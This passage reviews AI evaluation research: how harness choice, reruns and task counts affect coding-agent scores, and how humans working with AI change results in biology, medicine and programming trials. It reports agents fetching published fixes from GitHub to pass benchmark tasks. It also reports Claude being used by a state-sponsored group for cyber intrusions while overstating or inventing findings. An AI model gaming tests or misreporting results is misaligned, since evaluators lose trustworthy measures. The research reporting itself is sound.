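Results also vary between runs of the same configuration. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test items, each pairing a scenario with a type of user. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 items passed in some runs and failed in others. A tester who had changed the harness between two of those runs could easily have attributed the differences to the new harness.

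Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation and used it as a standard of comparison. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file tools and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single shell tool and no help managing its history. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of them in all three.

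At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The harnesses also did not appear to specialise in particular tasks. With two Qwen models, there were twelve cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on the same task in both of their runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and a different one succeeded each time in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

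Equal rates of change could conceal a small, steady advantage for one harness, because they count changes in both directions. The average differences are better evidence of whether the harnesses are equally good. Averaged over the four models on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In eight of twelve single-model comparisons, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

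The exceptions were specific to particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the output limit, whereas Claude Code prompts the model to continue. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with the limit causing the gap, but it isn't statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. With the same model on the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

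Reruns also revealed a false alarm. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that a team with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

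All of these results come from agents without internet access, because Liu and Han blocked the network and discarded their early results after finding that agents had fetched the published fix from GitHub. DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access did this in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. In a crossed design, this difference would look like an interaction effect, because a harness with a web tool would raise the scores of some models and not others for reasons unrelated to their skill at repairing software.

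### How many tasks a comparison needs

When testers compare two harnesses on the same tasks, only the tasks that one harness solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any such task. One or the other would then win five out of five by chance 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.3% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and six out of six 3.1% of the time. On 45 tasks, two runs typically disagree about six times, so a harness would have to win all six to meet the threshold.

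Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks will reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. At the usual rate of disagreement, no difference on 45 tasks would show up four times in five, which is the conventional standard for a reliable test. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points meets that standard. A common approximation gives nearly the same result. If f is the share of tasks on which two runs disagree and d is the true difference, the number of tasks needed is

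n ≈ 7.85 × f / d².

With f = 0.14 and d = 0.05, n is about 440. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 2,000 tasks.

Very large effects are easier to detect than the figure for 45 tasks implies, because a harness that makes a quarter of the tasks fail also raises the rate of disagreement. A small test can therefore detect a very bad pairing of model and harness, though it can't rank three good harnesses.

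This limits what Vats and Golev could conclude about success rates in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Within each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Even for the 8-point gap, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 18 points. Their results are therefore compatible with both no harness effect and one as large as those in Zhang and colleagues' grid.

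### Why the answers differ

Missing reruns explain some of the disagreement, but they don't explain the grid's results, because the two runs of each configuration there never differed by more than one task in 100. The choice of models and harnesses explains more. In Liu and Han's Claude Code runs on the hard tasks, average pass rates ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 81% for the strongest, a larger gap than any difference between good harnesses could produce.

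Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide the largest comparison of this kind. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per configuration. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that model effects spanned a range of 0.451 and harness effects a range of 0.087, so the model range was 5.2 times as wide. But the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much cheaper and weaker GPT-5-nano. Each model also ran in only two harnesses, the shared Terminus-2 and its own developer's, so the estimate for Codex, for example, comes entirely from OpenAI's models. The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' argument, which covers only models of similar ability.

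The best evidence that the results depend on which models are sampled comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. When the agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five models, but 1.45 with only the three models in the main results. Leaving out two models made the harness a larger source of variance than the model, although the tasks and harnesses stayed the same. A buyer should therefore calculate the shares from the models and harnesses on its own shortlist, and not expect the same shares to apply everywhere.

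The step limit may explain why a minimal harness did badly in one study and well in another, even though both used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, and their minimal harness often failed because it ran out of steps. Liu and Han allowed 300, so an agent that wasted steps could still finish, and their minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, did about as well as the two full products.

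Task length may also affect how much the harness matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. For four of the five models, the gap between the best and worst harness was widest on Terminal-Bench 4, where the agents had up to eight hours per task. That fits the argument that long tasks expose weaknesses in the harness. But Terminal-Bench 4 also had the fewest tasks, 63, and gave no partial credit, so chance would also widen the gaps there.

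Their most striking result resembles the invented example. The table gives the number of the 63 tasks solved in two of the harnesses.

| Model | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

When these scores are converted to percentages, the variance is about 31 for the model, 16 for the harness and 91 for the interaction between them. Li and colleagues repeated only the tasks that infrastructure faults had affected, so they had no reruns to show how much scores vary by chance. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its loss of 17 tasks in PI is much harder to explain that way. At the rate of change in Liu and Han's reruns, only about eight of 63 outcomes would change, and some of those changes would be improvements.

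The execution records suggest a cause. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs returns neither output nor an error, and 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks ended stuck on a hung command. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of its shell commands in PI, which protects it from this problem. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. These cases support Zhang and colleagues' claim that feedback from the harness is crucial, but they count against the same paper's stronger claim that no improvement in the model can make up for missing feedback.

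Large interaction effects may come mostly from a few bad pairings. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks, once each. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Adding the separate effects of Qwen and Goose would predict a score of about 50, so the pairing scored about 24 points lower than predicted.

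Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching a harness to each model works better than using one harness for all of them. They chose each model's best harness on one set of tasks and made the comparison on other tasks. Matching changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Most of the benefit for average scores probably comes from avoiding the worst pairings, which a good common harness also does.

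Some apparent harness effects come from the *adapter*, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A comparison of harnesses means little if one has a good adapter and another has a poor one. Shi and colleagues address part of this problem by building one adapter per benchmark and one per agent, then checking that the converted benchmarks give results comparable to the originals.

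### What pass rates leave out

A harness can lower a score by ending the run without a usable answer, even if the model is no worse at the task. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from differences in answer quality on clinical calculations and record searches. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on the questions that every harness answered differed by 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses. The share of attempts that produced any answer differed by up to 0.54. A company with this problem should check stopping rules and output formats before it pays for a stronger model.

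*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts valid completion separately from success. A run is valid if it ends normally and leaves something the evaluator can score, whether or not the work is right. The study ran several models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, and found that the harness with the best task scores for a model sometimes did not produce the most valid completions.

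Even a valid run may not include a genuine attempt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that an agent may finish normally after running the wrong specialist model or submitting predictions far worse than a trivial guess. It warns that, because of such runs, comparing the variance between configurations with the variance between reruns can mislead. It therefore analyses separately how often an agent makes a genuine attempt and how much the scores of genuine attempts vary.

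Harnesses often differ more in token use than in success rate. In Vats and Golev's study, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but it used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio for the study's other model was similar.

A 40-fold difference in tokens need not produce a 40-fold difference in cost. Vats and Golev themselves suspect that part of the gap comes from how each harness counts tokens. An agent also resends most of its history at every step, and vendors charge less for this repeated text. Liu and Han found that one model's vendor charged 29% of the normal price for repeated input and another's charged 3%. At list prices, the most expensive harness they tested cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.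 With that model, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 at 1.36 yuan. The difference of five successes could be due to chance.

Token use, like success, can depend on the combination of model and harness. The harness with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it the heaviest user of tokens.

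Spending more doesn't reliably improve results either. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $8 per solved task in PI and $38 in DeepSeek's harness.

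## What a human operator adds or takes away

The agents in those comparisons worked alone. In most deployed systems, a person writes the request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so the result also depends on that person. Testers have to measure whether the person makes the result better or worse, and their finding depends on what they compare the result with.

### Three quantities from three scores

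Let H be the score of people working without the AI system, A the score of the AI system alone, and T the score of the two together, all on the same tasks. Then

uplift = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

loss from human use = A − T.

*Uplift* is how much the AI improves the person's results. The *loss from human use* is how much worse the AI does with a person than without one, and it is negative when the person helps. *Synergy* is positive only when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Uplift and loss always add up to A − H, the AI's score alone minus the person's score alone, so both can be large when the AI is far ahead of the person.

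Suppose a company has 100 software faults to repair. Its engineers alone would repair 40 correctly, its coding agent alone would repair 60, and the engineers using the agent would repair 52. Uplift is 12 points, synergy is −8 and the loss from human use is 8. The agent's vendor can truthfully say that the agent improves the engineers' results, but the company would get more correct repairs from the agent alone.

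This can happen if the engineers look at every patch the agent writes and either keep it or replace it with their own. If they spoil a share s of its correct patches and fix a share r of its wrong ones, then

T = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)r.

With s = 0.30 and r = 0.25, they spoil 18 of the agent's 60 good patches and fix 10 of its 40 bad ones, which leaves 52. Now suppose the company buys a better agent that repairs 90 faults alone, and the engineers keep their habits. T rises to 65.5. Uplift has more than doubled, to 25.5 points, but synergy has fallen to −24.5, because the engineers have fewer bad patches to fix and more good ones to spoil. To improve on the new agent while fixing a quarter of its bad patches, they would have to spoil fewer than 3% of the good ones. (Real engineers would probably learn to trust it more.)

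Which quantity matters depends on the decision. A regulator who worries that a model will help amateurs do something dangerous needs to know the uplift. A firm deciding whether staff should edit an agent's work needs to know the loss from human use. But the staff may also be there to catch dangerous actions, and an average score doesn't measure that.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show, and because safety researchers and human performance researchers use it for different questions. As defined here, uplift can be negative.

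### The comparison group, the operator and the clock

H depends on what help the comparison group gets. Suppose novices score 20% on some task with no help, 35% with the internet, 55% with last year's model and 60% with the new one. The uplift from the new model is then 40, 25 or 5 points, depending on the comparison. The first figure has little use, because almost anyone can search the web. The second measures what language models have changed, and the third measures what releasing this model would change. A developer that reported only the third could announce a small uplift with every release while the total uplift from language models kept growing.

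Control groups can also get help that the study didn't intend. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, and that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or hear about the tasks from others. Each of these raises H and makes the uplift look smaller. The standard adds that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do.

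The operator's skill can determine whether using a model improves or worsens the work. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts who used a language model as a sounding board came closer to the quality of experts, but experts who let the model write the main content did worse because its draft anchored them.

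A longer trial can shrink or widen the gap between people with language models and people without them. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without. Part of their advantage was therefore speed, and a slower group can catch up if the trial lasts long enough. In the computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), scores rose over time on most benchmarks for novices with models and hardly moved for those without, so stopping early would have understated the uplift.

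### Novices at the bench

Hong's team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each goal, but no protocols or teacher. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. The people who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

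The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

There were nine completions in total, too few for the main comparison to show much. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

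Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with language models succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with models, with an interval of 15% to 52%. The data therefore don't rule out that models make novices less likely to succeed, or that they more than double the success rate. A regulator would respond very differently to these two results.

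The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is above 1, and it suggests that a fivefold effect is very unlikely for these people and these models. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people finished. The estimate for the three core tasks together is no more conclusive, at 1.32 with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

To measure partial progress, the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered supplies sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because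 a video shows what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like.

People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less. This is weak evidence against the models, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues also suspect that four hours of training in using language models was too little. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

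*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and argues from difficulties like these that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how an AI system changes what people do. The 22 steps support the case against hypothesis tests, because they showed a pattern that the pass rate missed. But developers' safety frameworks set danger levels, and a developer whose model is close to one needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a description of behaviour can explain but can't replace.

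### Novices at a screen

The second biology study found a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without language models, while 47 people with a technical background each worked either with them or without them throughout.

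Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could often take longer.

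One benchmark showed no uplift on a long virology design task. People without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed the uplift from help with finding it. As in the invented example, the comparison group's resources changed the result.

The study also measured A by giving the questions to models without a person. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253, a loss of about 24 points from human use. The loss was 18 points on LAB-Bench, a set of practical questions about laboratory research. On a test about human pathogens, using the models raised novices' scores by 31 points to 0.413, about the same as the 0.411 that the average model scored alone.

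On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The gap may not reflect synergy. A few participants had found questions from the benchmark posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web, while the models answered each question from a single prompt. A fair test of synergy would have given the models alone the same tools.

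In terms of the formula, the novices probably turned too many of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. About 83% of them tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Participants who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

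Both studies compared models from the same period with the internet, yet one found a large uplift and the other a small and uncertain one. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed in how much the model could do alone. On a multiple-choice question, a correct answer from the model completes the task, and the novice only has to copy it. In the laboratory, the model can do none of the task alone (A is zero) because a chat model can't handle laboratory equipment, so uplift can't exceed what the person manages to do with its advice. An evaluator who inferred laboratory uplift from the computer-based figure would have expected far more than Hong and colleagues found.

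### Patients and doctors

Knowing the answer isn't enough, even when the output is only a sentence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios. They asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or waiting for a routine appointment. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

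When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, drops of about 60 and 12 percentage points. They did about as well as the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. On the project's page, the researchers conclude that people would be better off using online searches or their own judgment.

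Part of the loss arises because the models received the whole scenario in writing when tested alone, while participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and saw that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Someone measuring a model's medical knowledge can reasonably treat the missing symptoms as a flaw in the comparison, but a health service that wants to offer the model to patients can't, because its patients will leave out symptoms too.

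All three models are now old, but they could already identify the relevant condition almost every time, so better medical knowledge could close very little of the gap. A newer model would have to get more information from the conversation, for example by asking about a symptom the patient hadn't mentioned. It would take a new trial to find out whether current models do this well enough.

Expertise doesn't guarantee synergy either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. Poor case descriptions, the explanation that fits Bean's participants, are a less convincing explanation here because physicians can presumably describe a case properly. They may have given too little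 weight to the model's good suggestions.

### Experienced programmers

The best-known trial with experts found that AI made them slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation METR, describes the trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

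Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval about 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed AI had made them 20% faster. However one interprets the slowdown, this is good evidence that people's own estimates of uplift can be badly wrong.

The result applies to a narrow case. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so H was high, and the projects had strict, often unwritten standards that an AI system could easily miss. A company's output also depends on review and release as well as time per task.

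METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results suggest that the slowdown had ended and that AI now gave a modest speedup or none.

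METR doesn't fully trust these results because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the first five out of the study, the researchers will measure an uplift of zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

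These problems probably made the measured speedup too small. They will also get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it, and this will make randomised trials of uplift hardest to run when the effect is large.

### When the pair beats both

Most of these studies found some uplift and little or no synergy. Older research shows the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying images or forecasting, and people with AI did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when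 people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people.

The formula predicts this last result because, when A is low, a person has many wrong answers to fix and few right ones to spoil. Most of the experiments predate chat models, so the averages are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to anyone who edits a model's answers. Tong's review of the field, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), calls the contrast between decisions and creative work a "performance paradox".

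More recent studies show that synergy is possible. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in programming. Its participants were 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour for each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The scores for the agent alone are for Claude Sonnet 4 working through Copilot.

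| Difficulty | Person alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
| Hard | 6.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| All | 18.89 | 0.67 | 31.11 |

Across all tasks, 28 of 90 attempts succeeded with the agent and 17 of 90 without it, a statistically significant synergy of 12.2 percentage points. In a survey, about half the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the agent suggested, so it was contributing ideas as well as carrying out instructions.

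But the result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. They accepted a task template only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its versions and no other leading model solved more than 10%. To make the tasks this hard for models, they added vague requirements, diagrams and undocumented old code. They also added tedious work to slow down people without AI. A was therefore close to zero by design, and when A is below H, synergy and uplift are the same number. *CentaurEval* shows that people and agents can solve more together than either can alone on tasks like these, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks unaided. The models they tested date from July 2025.

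A person can also help by commenting on an agent's work instead of taking it over. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, all at the freelance marketplace Upwork) tested agents on 322 simple jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Expert freelancers graded each result against a list of criteria and commented on the failures, and the agent tried again. One round of this raised the share of jobs completed from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5.

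In this setup, the person could not reduce the number of jobs that passed, because only failed jobs went back to the agent. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, since an agent that tries again without any comments will sometimes succeed. The commenters were also the graders, so they knew exactly what a passing result required, while an ordinary customer would know less.

*UpBench* also gives a formula for when the help is worth its price. If a job is worth V when it succeeds, a method with success rate s and cost c has an expected value of sV − c. Paying for a reviewer makes sense when V exceeds

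V* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate).

If a review costs $10 per job and raises the success rate by 11.5 percentage points, as with Claude Sonnet 4, the break-even job value V* is about $87. The review is therefore worth its cost on a $200 job but not on a $50 one. The formula assigns a failed job a value of zero, so it undervalues the reviewer when a bad result does harm.

### Whether joint tests should be standard

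Kulveit and colleagues propose that evaluators routinely test people and AI together. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so benchmarks of AI working alone lead them to build systems that replace people. Skills such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty count for little in such tests. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who showed that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. A buyer who ranked models only by how well they perform without people could therefore choose the wrong one.

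They don't want to abandon tests of AI alone. Their scheme has three tiers:

- Standalone benchmarks would screen every model for basic capability, quickly and cheaply.
- Simulated users would stand in for people while developers improve the design.
- Tests with real participants would come last, for systems close to deployment.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first project that would use real faults from open-source software to compare four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people handing work to the AI and reviewing it later. The first three would give H, A and T on the same tasks, which few of the studies above did. Participants would also solve other problems without AI before and after, to see whether using it had improved or weakened their own skills.

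The obvious objection to trials with human operators is their cost. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, about 22,600 hours in total, and the trial still had too few successes to settle its main question. AISI's cyber tests, by contrast, cost around $10 per run. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and crowdsource participants, as the LMArena leaderboard already does, and that most model versions would never need the third tier.

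People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Testing each person with and without AI, as *CentaurEval* did, removes some of that noise. Skill in working with AI is harder to account for, because two groups may differ in it even if they match on everything else. Kulveit and colleagues admit that their plan requires measuring this skill first.

Simulated users would avoid much of the cost, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that simulations probably leave out fatigue, emotion and the full variety of real people. Bean's team found that simulated conversations did not predict the trouble its trial participants had. If the simulated patient lists every symptom clearly, a system will pass the second tier even if it would fail the third.

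The most serious objection to studies with human operators is that their results are out of date by the time they are published. Hong's trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models while the participants were still working. *CentaurEval* tested the models available in July 2025 and appeared at a conference in 2026. A benchmark that tests AI alone can add a new model within days.

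A success rate with a given model is out of date once people stop using that model, but an observation about people may hold for years, such as that they leave out symptoms when describing an illness or that developers misjudge their own speed. The cheapest way to keep joint tests useful is probably to look for findings about people and to repeat a small part of the trial with each new model. The control group needs repeating too, because the internet that people search without an AI system now contains a good deal of AI.

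A joint test would add little for a refund service that runs without staff. It is worth the expense where the result depends on what a person does with the model's output, especially where A is high, because a test of the model alone can then be most misleading about the system in use.

### The share of work and the difference made

When no trial exists, a tempting shortcut is to estimate how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, gives such a figure. Anthropic had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. It estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four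 to six critical decisions per campaign.

This is a striking measure of autonomy, but not of uplift. Uplift is T − H, and the report describes only T. Finding H would require knowing how many of the thirty organisations the same group would have broken into with its other tools and staff. A state-sponsored group may already have had skilled people and conventional software, so H may have been well above zero.

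An AI system's share of the work can be larger or smaller than the difference it makes to the outcome. A translation agency may use software to produce 90% of the words in a contract that its translators could have finished by themselves. The software saves time, but the client gets the same contract. An amateur chemist may do 99% of the work on a project but be stuck on a single step. If a model supplies that step, it does only 1% of the work, but the chemist could not have finished the project without it.

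A high share does suggest one kind of uplift. If people previously did all the work by hand and now do only 10% to 20% of it, the same staff could in principle run at most five to ten times as many operations. This assumes that each task the AI does would have taken people as long as each task they still do. Much of what the AI did may have replaced ordinary automated tools rather than people's time. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results, which reduces the saving.

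For a defender, the number of organisations attacked may matter more than the attackers' success rate against any one of them. A group that needs far fewer people for each target can attack targets it would once have ignored, even if it is no more skilled than before. Estimating that effect would require data on how many people such groups employ and how many operations they ran before they had AI and run now. A developer can see only the part of this activity that passes through its own service.

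## When tests of the parts predict the whole

Testing the parts of a system together is expensive, and the results are soon out of date, so evaluators often test each part separately. A company might know that its coding agent usually writes correct patches, that its test suite catches most faults and that its reviewers catch most of the rest. It then concludes that the deployed system will work because each part passed its own test.

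This inference saves a great deal of work, and without it a company would have to retest everything after every change. It is sound under three conditions:

- The tester knows the connections between the parts, including what each one passes to the next and in what form.
- The parts make errors independently of one another.
- In use, each part receives inputs like the ones it received in its test.

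In Chen and colleagues' formula f(L, C, D), tests of the parts cover the language models L and the other components C, but not the design D that connects them. Suppose the login patch is 600 lines long and the review page shows only the first 500. The agent and the reviewer could both pass their own tests, and the reviewer would still approve 100 lines that nobody had read. Connections can also change after the test. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far derived their rules for building teams of agents from systems without a user, so adding a user introduces a connection those rules don't cover.

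The parts' errors are not independent when they share a cause. If the employee's request mentions only the website, the agent and the reviewer may both forget the phone app, because they read the same request.

The condition on inputs often fails because testers use clean inputs, while in a working system a component receives another component's output, mistakes included. Even rewording an input without changing its meaning can affect performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded agents' instructions in this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University. The drop in performance varied widely between models, although most of the same models coped well with tool failures that the researchers caused on purpose.

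### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of overall success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each of a system's ten steps succeeds 95% of the time in tests, the whole system fails about two times in five. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If small changes in the wording that one step passes to the next lower each step's success rate from 95% to 90%, overall success falls from about 60% to about 35%.

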